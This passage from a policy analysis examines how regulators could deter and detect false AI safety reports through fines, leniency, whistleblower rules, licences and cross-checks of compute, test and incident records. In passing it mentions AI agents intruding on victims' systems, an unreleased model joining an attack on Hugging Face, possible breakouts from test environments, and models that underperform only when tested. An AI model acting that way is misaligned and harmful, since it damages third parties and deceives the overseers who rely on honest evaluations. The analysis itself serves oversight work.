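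Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new firms. It is unclear which terms apply to Faculty. OpenAI said that it would redact only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

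A company's redactions can still hide important findings, because the details it most wants to protect are often those that show how dangerous a model is. This problem would be smaller if a regulator or a second evaluator could read the full text and decide whether each redaction is justified.

The companies have also discussed barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once, so that it can't carry secrets between them. With so few evaluators, this could leave some developers without one. It would also make each evaluator depend on a single client.

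An evaluator may hold back even when nobody edits its report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

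Embedded evaluators also rely on staff who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

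California may replace some of these promises with legal duties. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing during training would cover models before release, when SB 53 requires no public report on them. The legislature would have to pass these changes, and unless it also changed SB 813's payment rule, developers could keep paying the organisations that verify their claims.

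## Fines, leniency and whistleblowers

An audit deters false reports only if a developer caught lying loses something. In the invented example used earlier, the lie is worth $60 million to the developer, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed $60 million to deter it.

### What the statutory fines deter

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a false report counts as one violation and gains the developer more than that, the fine won't deter it even if the Attorney General is certain to prove the lie.

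SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. A system card with a false test result could arguably violate the law in four ways: by making a false statement about catastrophic risk, by falsely claiming that the developer followed its own framework, by failing to comply with the reporting rules, and by breaching the framework itself. The fines could then total $4 million. In New York and Illinois, where the maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation, fines for the same four violations could total $10 million in each state.

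The table compares these amounts with the EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover for a developer with $20 billion in sales.

| Chance of detection | California, one violation ($1 million) | Three states, four violations each ($24 million) | EU maximum ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $1.2 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $4.8 million | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $12 million | $300 million |

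Only the EU fine can deter a lie worth $60 million to a developer, and only if the chance of detection is above 10 percent. If the chance is 20 percent, California would have to prove more than 300 violations and win the maximum fine for each to deter the same lie. The EU fine is also a weaker deterrent for smaller companies. A developer with $2 billion in sales faces a fine of at most $60 million, so its expected fine is at most $12 million if the chance of detection is 20 percent. Yet complying with the reporting duties may cost it as much as it costs a larger rival.

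### What else a caught developer loses

A developer may also face court orders and penalties under older laws, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Companies that misled investors have paid far more than SB 53's maximum penalty. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures about AI, cites two cases. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million for failing to disclose a huge data breach, and Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the misuse of users' data.

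Customers can cancel contracts and shareholders can sell when a company is caught misreporting. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.02 percent fall in the share price costs the owners $300 million, the same as the fine needed when the chance of detection is 20 percent. But the share price may not fall when an understatement comes to light, because investors learn that the model is better than they thought. Market losses are therefore a more reliable penalty for exaggeration than for understatement.

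Private lawsuits deter misreporting less than they could, because customers and victims have to rely on other laws to sue. New York's act gives individuals no right to sue over a violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), and only California's Attorney General can collect SB 53's fines.

The chance of detection in these calculations includes the chance that a prosecutor takes the case. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI even though the state has a financial reason to be lenient. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

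### How heavier fines can backfire

Legislators could simply raise the fines, but courts sometimes punish honest companies. Let q be the chance that a court wrongly finds an honest report false. Honesty then costs qF on average and lying costs pF, so honesty pays when

(p − q)F > G.

If an honest report has a 2 percent chance of being fined (q) and a false one has a 5 percent chance (p), the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter a lie worth $60 million. A fine that large costs an honest developer an expected $40 million per report. If p rises to 50 percent and q stays the same, a fine of about $125 million is enough, and the honest developer's expected loss falls to $2.5 million. Better detection therefore protects honest developers as well as deterring dishonest ones, because regulators can set a lower fine.

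Business groups objected even to SB 53's $1 million maximum fine, calling it excessive for "a possible paperwork error". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their request for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state can penalise it. This would be reasonable for a missing web address, but it would also let a developer knowingly report a false test result, wait to be caught and then correct it without a fine. SB 53 already addresses part of the objection by tying the size of the fine to the severity of the violation.

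Another objection is that the ban on misleading statements discourages companies from discussing catastrophic risk at all. Suppose a blog post about a model's dangers is worth $100,000 to a developer, and its lawyers see a 1 percent chance that a court will find the post misleading. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $10,000, so the developer publishes the post. Raising the fine to $300 million increases the expected penalty to $3 million, which is more than the post is worth, so the developer decides not to publish it.

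Supporters of the law can reply that its good-faith exception protects honest and reasonable statements, and that large developers have to discuss catastrophic risk in their system cards anyway. This reply is convincing for the required documents but weaker for interviews and blog posts, where a company can legally stay silent and finds out only in court whether its statement counts as reasonable. A legislature that wanted much heavier fines could apply them only to required reports and keep the lower maximum for voluntary statements.

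### Penalising a failure to test

Heavy fines for hiding bad results can also discourage developers from looking for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

A law could address this by listing the required tests, making developers enter a result for each one, and fining them for every blank. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 40 percent chance of a bad result, which would oblige the developer to spend $60 million on safeguards. If the test itself costs $1 million, testing and reporting honestly costs $25 million on average. Blank entries are easy to notice, and if the regulator catches 90 percent of skipped tests, a fine of about $28 million would make testing cheaper than skipping.

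If the regulator instead presumed that an untested model was dangerous, much as China assigns a default value to untested coal, a developer that skipped the test would have to pay the full $60 million for safeguards. Either rule would need to set a minimum level of elicitation. The law would also have to keep the fine for hiding results, or developers would run the test and conceal a bad score.

SB 53 has no such list and relies on each large developer's own framework, so a developer that promises more tests has more promises it can be fined for breaking.

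### When confession pays

A developer may discover after filing that a report was wrong, or it may have lied and begun to worry about getting caught. If it stays silent, it expects to lose pF. Let L be the total cost of confessing, including any reduced fine, the duties it had avoided and lawsuits. Confession pays when L is less than pF. But if L is also less than the gain from lying, a developer can profit by lying first and confessing later. A leniency rule therefore needs

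G < L < pF.

With a $400 million penalty and a 20 percent chance of detection, pF is $80 million. A developer that confesses and takes on the $60 million in duties it had avoided could therefore pay up to $20 million more and still do better than by staying silent. If pF is below G, no discount can meet both conditions. This is the case in California if the fine is all the developer fears, because one violation with a 20 percent chance of detection carries an expected fine of $200,000. Even a full pardon would then be worth little.

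Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that leniency for offenders who confess saves the state the cost of investigating them and hardly changes deterrence, provided they pay only slightly less than the expected penalty. In a 1993 paper on pollution, Malik found that when firms report their own violations, the regulator needs fewer audits but has to impose penalties more often, which is also costly. Innes added in 1999 that confession is especially useful when the offender can still repair the damage, because offenders who would never have been caught then repair it too. Similarly, an AI developer that admits early to understating a model's capability can add safeguards before anyone misuses the model.

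The value of confessing can also change suddenly. If an employee resigns and takes copies of the test logs, the chance of detection might rise from 20 to 50 percent, raising the expected fine, pF, from $80 million to $200 million. The developer would then want to confess before the employee reached the Attorney General. To reward earlier confessions, the regulator could reduce the discount once a witness has come forward or an investigation has begun.

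### Safe harbours and bonds

SB 53 lets developers amend incident reports but does not lower penalties for those that report their own violations. Brundage and colleagues describe a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. They would exclude certain serious cases and cases involving bad faith.

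IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think tank's summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, also proposes a safe harbour, but from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A developer has less to lose by confessing if it is protected from state fines, and less still if it is also protected from victims' lawsuits, but protection from lawsuits gives it less reason to prevent harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against a cruder version, in which companies get blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

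For voluntary schemes, Kolt and his co-authors suggest a kind of bond. Developers would pay money in advance and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. For example, a developer might pay $100 million and get back $20 million at the end of each of the next five years. The scheme would already hold the money, so it wouldn't have to collect a fine from a company that may have gone bankrupt.

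But the deterrent shrinks with each repayment. At 20 percent detection, the bond deters misreporting that would gain the developer up to $20 million in the first year, but only up to $4 million in the fifth. Requiring a new payment with each new model would keep the balance up. Developers also lose the use of the money, which at an interest rate of 8 percent would cost this developer about $24 million over the five years. Paying interest on the bond could avoid most of that cost.

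### What whistleblowers add

Employees can reveal a deleted test run that no outside auditor knows about. Suppose ten people know about it, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If better protection doubled each person's chance to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to 65 percent, and the penalty needed to deter the $60 million lie would fall from about $150 million to $92 million. A company could respond by telling fewer people, but a very small team would find it hard to run and conceal a large evaluation.

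Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. They revealed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of what it recovers, and 14 percent in other industries.

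*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) puts less weight on money. It found apparent moral motives in at least 87 percent of its cases and financial ones in 27 percent, but few of these whistleblowers could have claimed a reward. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. The sample came from lists of famous whistleblowers who had succeeded, so it can't show how many employees knew of wrongdoing and kept quiet.

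SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and report to directors every quarter.

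LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older state law also protects other employees when they report violations, such as a misleading statement, to the authorities. Contractors generally lack protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it. Business groups had opposed the special rules altogether, arguing that existing law was sufficient and that the "specific and substantial danger" test was too subjective.

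SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a deleted test may have no protection under this section of the law.

The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. If the penalty for a false report were $300 million, and silencing a witness cut the chance of detection from 50 to 20 percent, retaliation would reduce the developer's expected penalty by $90 million. An employee can sue for damages, which may deter retaliation more than the fine does, but a lawsuit can take years.

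SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites awards of about $600 million in 2023. Beri and Baker recommend similar percentages for AI. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would receive at most $100,000 to $300,000 for each one, and the SEC's scheme covers only cases with penalties above $1 million. Suppose reporting a false system card has a 50 percent chance of costing an employee $10 million in pay and shares, and a 50 percent chance of leading to a fine. With a 20 percent award, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for the expected award to outweigh the employee's expected loss of $5 million. Rewards would therefore work much better with EU-sized fines than with California's.

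### A licence worth buying only for compliant developers

Fines and rewards both depend on someone proving a violation. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a rule under which developers of non-compliant models choose to stay out of the market. The regulator charges an entry fee, C, and offers licences that cap a developer's earnings at an amount that depends on its model's test performance and never exceeds R.

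In a simple version, the developer pays a $10 million fee to have its model tested, then can earn up to $200 million if the model passes and nothing if it fails. Suppose a non-compliant model has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Its developer then expects to earn no more than 0.05 × $200 million = $10 million, which at best covers the fee. The developer of a compliant model with a 60 percent chance of passing can expect to earn up to $120 million, so it applies. In general, this works if non-compliant models pass at a rate no higher than C/R, where C is the fee and R is the most a developer can earn, and compliant models pass at a higher rate.

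The licence's value can also depend on a series of results. Suppose the law requires a model to resist more than 90 percent of attempts to misuse it. The value starts at the $10 million fee, grows by 10 percent each time the model resists an attack and shrinks by 90 percent each time it fails. If the model resists exactly 90 percent of attacks, the expected value stays the same, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. After 20 independent attacks, the developer of a model that resists 98 percent can expect a licence worth about $47 million, while one whose model resists 85 percent can expect about $3.6 million.

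Singh and colleagues prove that rules of this kind can separate all compliant developers from all others only if a random mixture of non-compliant models is always non-compliant too. The set of non-compliant results must also be closed, a technical condition about its boundary. Many checklists fail the mixture requirement. Suppose the law requires a model to resist more than 75 percent of attacks in both biology and cybersecurity. One model resists all the biology attacks but only 60 percent of the cyberattacks, and another does the reverse. Neither complies, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, resists 80 percent in both fields and passes.

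The regulator can close this loophole with a stricter rule, but that rule also excludes some compliant developers. It can also use a weighted average of the scores, but then strength in one field offsets weakness in another. With equal weights, both models in the example average 80 percent and would pass on their own, which is a bad result if either weakness could lead to a catastrophe.

In one of the paper's experiments, two image classifiers had to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. The licence for the compliant model reached its cap of 250, while the other model's developer couldn't recover a fee of 15. The experiment shows that the mathematics can work with real data, but it didn't include a developer trying to mislead the regulator.

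The theory assumes that developers know how their own models will perform, care about expected profit and can't change how a model behaves during the test. The last assumption is the hardest to meet for dangerous capabilities, because a developer could get a valuable licence with a model that underperforms only when tested. The fee could also be very large. If a developer could earn $20 billion and non-compliant models passed 5 percent of the time, the fee would have to be $1 billion. The licence controls only what a developer earns from selling a model, so it gives developers no reason to be honest about models they keep in-house.

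## Checking reports against independent records

A regulator can prove a report false much more easily if someone other than its author keeps a record of the same facts. Tax authorities often have such records because employers report wages and banks report interest payments. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, measured how much difference these records make.

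### Tax returns and methane

An experiment in Denmark covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. Auditors found that people had left out about 42 percent of the income that no one else reported to the authority, such as earnings from self-employment, but only about 0.3 percent of the income that an employer or bank also reported. Third parties reported most income in Denmark, so people evaded tax on only about 2 percent of income overall.

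The next year, the authority sent a random group of taxpayers letters threatening an audit. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most people declared their wages in full because they couldn't hide them. But the experiment didn't assign people to different kinds of income, so those most willing to cheat may have chosen self-employment. Auditors may also have missed cash wages that employer and employee both hid.

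A regulator could check a developer's report of rented computing power against the cloud company's billing records, much as a tax authority checks reported wages against employers' records. The cloud company has a reason to keep complete records because it wants to charge for every hour the developer uses. A capability score from the developer's own test is more like self-employed income, which often has no independent record to check it against.

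Official figures for methane emissions can be far from the true amount when nobody measures emissions directly. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, used data from more than 30 flights over regions that produced 70 percent of the onshore oil and gas in the contiguous United States in 2023. They estimated that the industry there emitted about 8 million tonnes of methane a year, about five times what the EPA reported. Their range for emissions from all sources was 7.8 to 10 million tonnes, so measurement error can't explain a fivefold gap. Each flight lasted only about two hours in daylight, but the results agreed well with other measurements.

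The gap between official estimates and measured methane emissions varies from place to place. A satellite observed 45 regions that account for half the world's onshore oil and gas production and found emissions 50 percent above official estimates on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases* (2026). In the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, emissions were nearly four times the EPA's estimate, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Are Downplaying Methane Leaks in America's Biggest Oil Field*. A regulator therefore couldn't correct every report by multiplying it by the same number.

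None of this proves that a company lied. The EPA's figures are estimates, and an honest company can apply a poor formula. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions* describes the figures as based on industry-reported data. The fund's neutrality is also open to question, because it owned the satellite and campaigns for lower emissions. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* reports that the fund lost contact with the $88 million satellite after about a year, so a regulator that relies on one outside source can lose that source suddenly.

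### Records that could contradict an AI report

| Reported item | Independent record | Who holds it | Precision | Can a regulator get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud bills and usage logs | Cloud provider | Nearly exact for chips and hours | The state AI laws appear to give no routine access; the European Commission can ask the developer for its copies |
| Compute | Chip deliveries | Chip makers, resellers, US export agencies | Good for direct sales, poor after resale | US export and customs agencies can see export filings; the public can't |
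| Compute | Power use | Utilities, data centre operators | Rough guide to the number of chips | The EU requires energy reports from larger data centres; elsewhere it may take a subpoena |
| Compute | Outside estimates | Epoch AI | Within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 | Yes, they are public |
| Capability | Tests by METR and by British and American government testers | The testers | Often wide margins of error | Only published results, unless the tester agrees to share more |
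| Capability | Performance after release | Customers and researchers | Good evidence of ability, weak evidence of inability | Yes, for the public version |
| Incidents | Victims' logs | The victim | Good for actions on the victim's systems | If the victim agrees, or by subpoena |
| All three | Filings to investors | The SEC | More often words than figures | Yes, once public |
| All three | Filings to other governments | The other government | Two significant figures for compute in EU notifications | Usually only under an agreement to share |

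Cloud billing records are the best independent records for checking reports of compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could support AI regulation, found that providers already record the type of hardware a customer rents and the hours it uses. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter these records. They could more easily disguise patterns in power use or network traffic, though this would probably slow their computing work.

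However, a cloud provider may have reasons to protect a customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own most of the large data centres outside China that can train large models, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All three have also invested in leading AI developers. Google trains its own frontier models on its own chips, so its cloud bills would not be an independent check on its reports.

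Delivery records may not show which developer ends up with a chip. A chip may pass from its maker to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Export filings also don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where many frontier models are trained. Outsiders can estimate total supply, as Epoch AI did when it put shipments of one family of Google's chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. But a total doesn't show which developer received the chips or what it did with them.

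A determined person can fake physical evidence too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used non-working copies of the missing servers, with fake labels and serial numbers, to fool inspectors. A power meter could help expose such copies, because they use no electricity.

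### Estimating a training run from outside

Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out a standard way to estimate training compute from hardware:

compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and utilisation is 40 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

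50,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

A regulator working from outside records might know the number of chips and days only to within 10 percent, and would have to assume that utilisation was between 30 and 50 percent. The estimated total ranges from 0.94 × 10^26 if every error pushes it down to 2.4 × 10^26 if every error pushes it up. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a more likely range is about 1.1 to 2.0 × 10^26.

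A developer that understates the run's compute fivefold reports 3.1 × 10^25 operations. For 50,000 chips running for 90 days, that implies utilisation of only 8 percent, which is far enough outside the normal range to expose the false report. A developer that understates the compute by 10 percent reports 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The check doesn't catch this, because the implied utilisation of 36 percent is ordinary.

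The check also can't settle close cases at the threshold. If the developer reported 0.99 × 10^26 operations, just below the level that triggers the state laws, it could explain the figure by claiming 10 percent fewer chips, 10 percent fewer days and 31 percent utilisation. Exact cloud records would rule out that explanation, because with 50,000 chips and 90 days the same report implies utilisation of about 25 percent, but they still wouldn't expose the 10 percent understatement of compute.

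The regulator also needs to know how precisely the chips stored each number. Many chips run about twice as fast when they use 8 bits per number instead of 16. A regulator that wrongly assumed 16 bits could accept a report that gave only about half the true number of operations.

Epoch AI rates its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, with 90 percent bounds of a factor of 3, 10 and 31 respectively. The table applies these bounds to the same training run, assuming the central estimate is correct.

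| Source of the estimate | Lowest plausible total | Exposes a report of 3.1 × 10^25? | Exposes a report of 1.4 × 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware records, as above | 9.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Epoch, confident | 5.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Epoch, likely | 1.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Epoch, speculative | 5.0 × 10^24 | No | No |

Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is speculative because it relies on second-hand accounts of the training run. Even a figure rated as confident may not be independent of the developer, because Epoch gives that rating to compute figures that developers publish themselves, and these could be false. Epoch also records fine-tuning compute separately, while SB 53 includes it in the total, so a regulator would have to adjust the figures before comparing them.

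Power use is a separate check on the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's peak power demand by multiplying each chip's power by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for other server hardware and 1.08 for cooling and similar needs. If each of the 50,000 chips uses 700 watts, peak demand is about 69 megawatts. A developer's claim to have only 10,000 chips would imply a peak of about 14 megawatts.

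But a power meter doesn't show what the chips were doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 20 percent of its compute for training and 80 percent for answering users, but uses all of it to train one model. In the example above, that claim would produce the fivefold understatement. The hardware check exposes it only if the regulator knows that all 50,000 chips worked on the same run.

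Cloud providers may be able to tell training from other work. Large training runs keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate and exchange data between them in regular patterns. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites research in which software used data on hardware activity to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the software, and the test cases were far smaller than frontier training runs. Even at the same accuracy, the software would misclassify about 10 of 200 honestly reported training runs, so a regulator should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of misreporting.

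A developer could also split one training run among several providers, each of which would see only a small part. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore suggests, as do Avellar and Grunewald, that providers coordinate their records, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Tests, victims' logs and other filings

Outside tests of capability leave more room for dispute. METR's standard estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, so it would be consistent with a developer's report of either 8 or 30 hours. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI published evidence from the US center that went against OpenAI's own view of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy. Another developer could leave such a result out, and the public would then depend on the testers to disclose it.

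Performance after release can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a system card reports no successes in 100 attempts at a task, and customers soon succeed in 3 percent of their attempts with the same model. If the true success rate in the developer's tests had been 3 percent, the developer would have had only about a 5 percent chance (0.97^100) of seeing no successes. A regulator would have good reason to ask for the developer's test logs. The report could still be honest if customers used better tools. This check also works poorly for biological weapons, because the public version should refuse to help and nobody wants customers to try.

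Victims' logs can show what happened in an incident and how many incidents a developer leaves out of its reports. Suppose victims recorded 20 intrusions by a developer's agents, and 10 of these are among the 40 intrusions that the developer reported. The developer appears to have reported half of the intrusions, which suggests a total of about 80. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second sample.

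The estimate is accurate only if the developer is equally likely to report intrusions that victims noticed and intrusions they missed. The developer has more reason to report an intrusion that the victim knows about, so the true total is probably higher than 80. If an agent breaks out of a test environment but stays on its developer's network, there is also no outside victim to record the breakout.

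Filings to investors sometimes contain figures or admissions that a regulator can compare with a system card. Filings to another government can be more useful because they cover the same facts. If a developer told the European Commission that it had used 1.6 × 10^26 operations but behaved as though California's law didn't apply, California would have strong evidence of a violation. A smaller discrepancy could be innocent. For example, a developer might report 1.1 × 10^26 in Europe, including 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data that it argues California's law doesn't count. California would probably need a confidentiality agreement with the Commission to see the European figure, because the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable one.

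### Comparing developers with one another

A regulator can also use one developer's report to check another's. In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed yardstick competition, in which regulators base the price each local monopoly may charge on the costs of similar firms. A firm then can't raise its own price by exaggerating its costs. The method works best when the firms face similar conditions.

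An AI regulator could ask several developers to run the same test on models with similar training compute, then audit those with unusually low scores. Suppose honest scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between one developer's score and the average of four others then has a standard deviation of

√(10² + 10²/4) ≈ 11 points.

A score looks unusual by the common standard of two standard deviations only if it is at least about 22 points below the others' average. If the average is 65 and duties begin at 60, a developer whose model really scores 65 can report 59 without standing out. A report of 30 would attract an audit. Comparing developers' scores is therefore better for finding large understatements than small ones near a threshold. A developer with an unusual score may also be honest, for example if it trained its model for a narrow purpose.

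If all five developers understate by 20 points, the gaps between them don't change and the regulator finds nothing. They wouldn't need a secret agreement to do this, because an industry standard can give them all the same favourable method. For example, if every developer followed the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines on distillation, their figures would agree but would all omit the larger model's training. Developers could also all understate by mistake, because none of them knows a technique that would greatly improve their models' performance.

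Random audits can reveal errors that a whole group shares. In Gujarat, a plant with a false reading looked much like its neighbours until the engineering colleges took their own readings. Similarly, if a regulator independently tested two randomly chosen models and both scored about 20 points above their developers' reports, it would have reason to doubt the other developers' scores too.

Competition may make collusion harder, because a developer benefits when a rival has to accept burdensome duties. Rivals also have the expertise to recognise an implausible report. But a developer that understates its own models' capabilities may not want to draw attention to the practice.

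### Models that never go on sale

When a developer uses a model only in-house, customers can't test it, and outside evaluators can test it only if the developer invites them. If the model takes part in an attack, the victim's logs may still show what it can do, as happened when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but by then the model has done harm.

Compute records can at least show that a large training run may have taken place. Compute accounting compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator has declared and verified. If the centre could have performed 10^27 operations in a year and the operator can account for 9.5 × 10^26, the remaining 5 × 10^25 isn't enough for a hidden training run above the state threshold of 10^26. If the operator can account for only 6 × 10^26, the remainder could conceal a run four times the threshold.

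The remainder can also have an innocent explanation. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have required 1.5 × 10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If the same ratio applied to the declared 6 × 10^26, the chips would have performed 9 × 10^26 operations, leaving only 10^26 unexplained. The regulator would need a rule for counting repeated calculations before it could rely on the result.

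*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a developer could also describe the stages of one large training run as several unrelated smaller runs. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether each run started from the previous run's weights. Even complete compute records would not show what the model can do. They would mainly help the regulator decide which unreleased models to ask about.

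### Secrecy and privacy

Records that expose a false report can also expose trade secrets. A cloud log shows when a developer began a large training run and how big it was. A rival could use this to guess when the developer's next model will appear. Google, Amazon and Microsoft both build AI models and rent out computing power, so if they had to examine their customers' work, they would be examining the work of competitors. If providers shared records to catch training runs split between them, even more rivals would see the information.

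Cloud providers generally can't inspect customers' code or data, and many customers rely on that. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests giving regulators summary data on request, while keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation needs them. It also suggests limiting checks to customers that use very large amounts of compute, which would spare most businesses and researchers. Regulators could reduce the commercial risk further by having providers send records to them instead of to one another.

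Chip makers may eventually be able to reduce how much developers have to reveal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would produce signed measurements of the compute used in a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining such measurements to prove that no run exceeded a threshold, without disclosing what each run did. These methods would still depend on secure chips and a complete list of the data centres the developer uses.

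Stricter checks on cloud companies could also encourage developers to build their own data centres or rent computing power abroad. Avoiding a few duties worth $60 million would rarely justify building a data centre, but a developer already planning one would have another reason to go ahead. A reporting rule that covered rented chips but not a developer's own would therefore be easiest for the richest developers to avoid.
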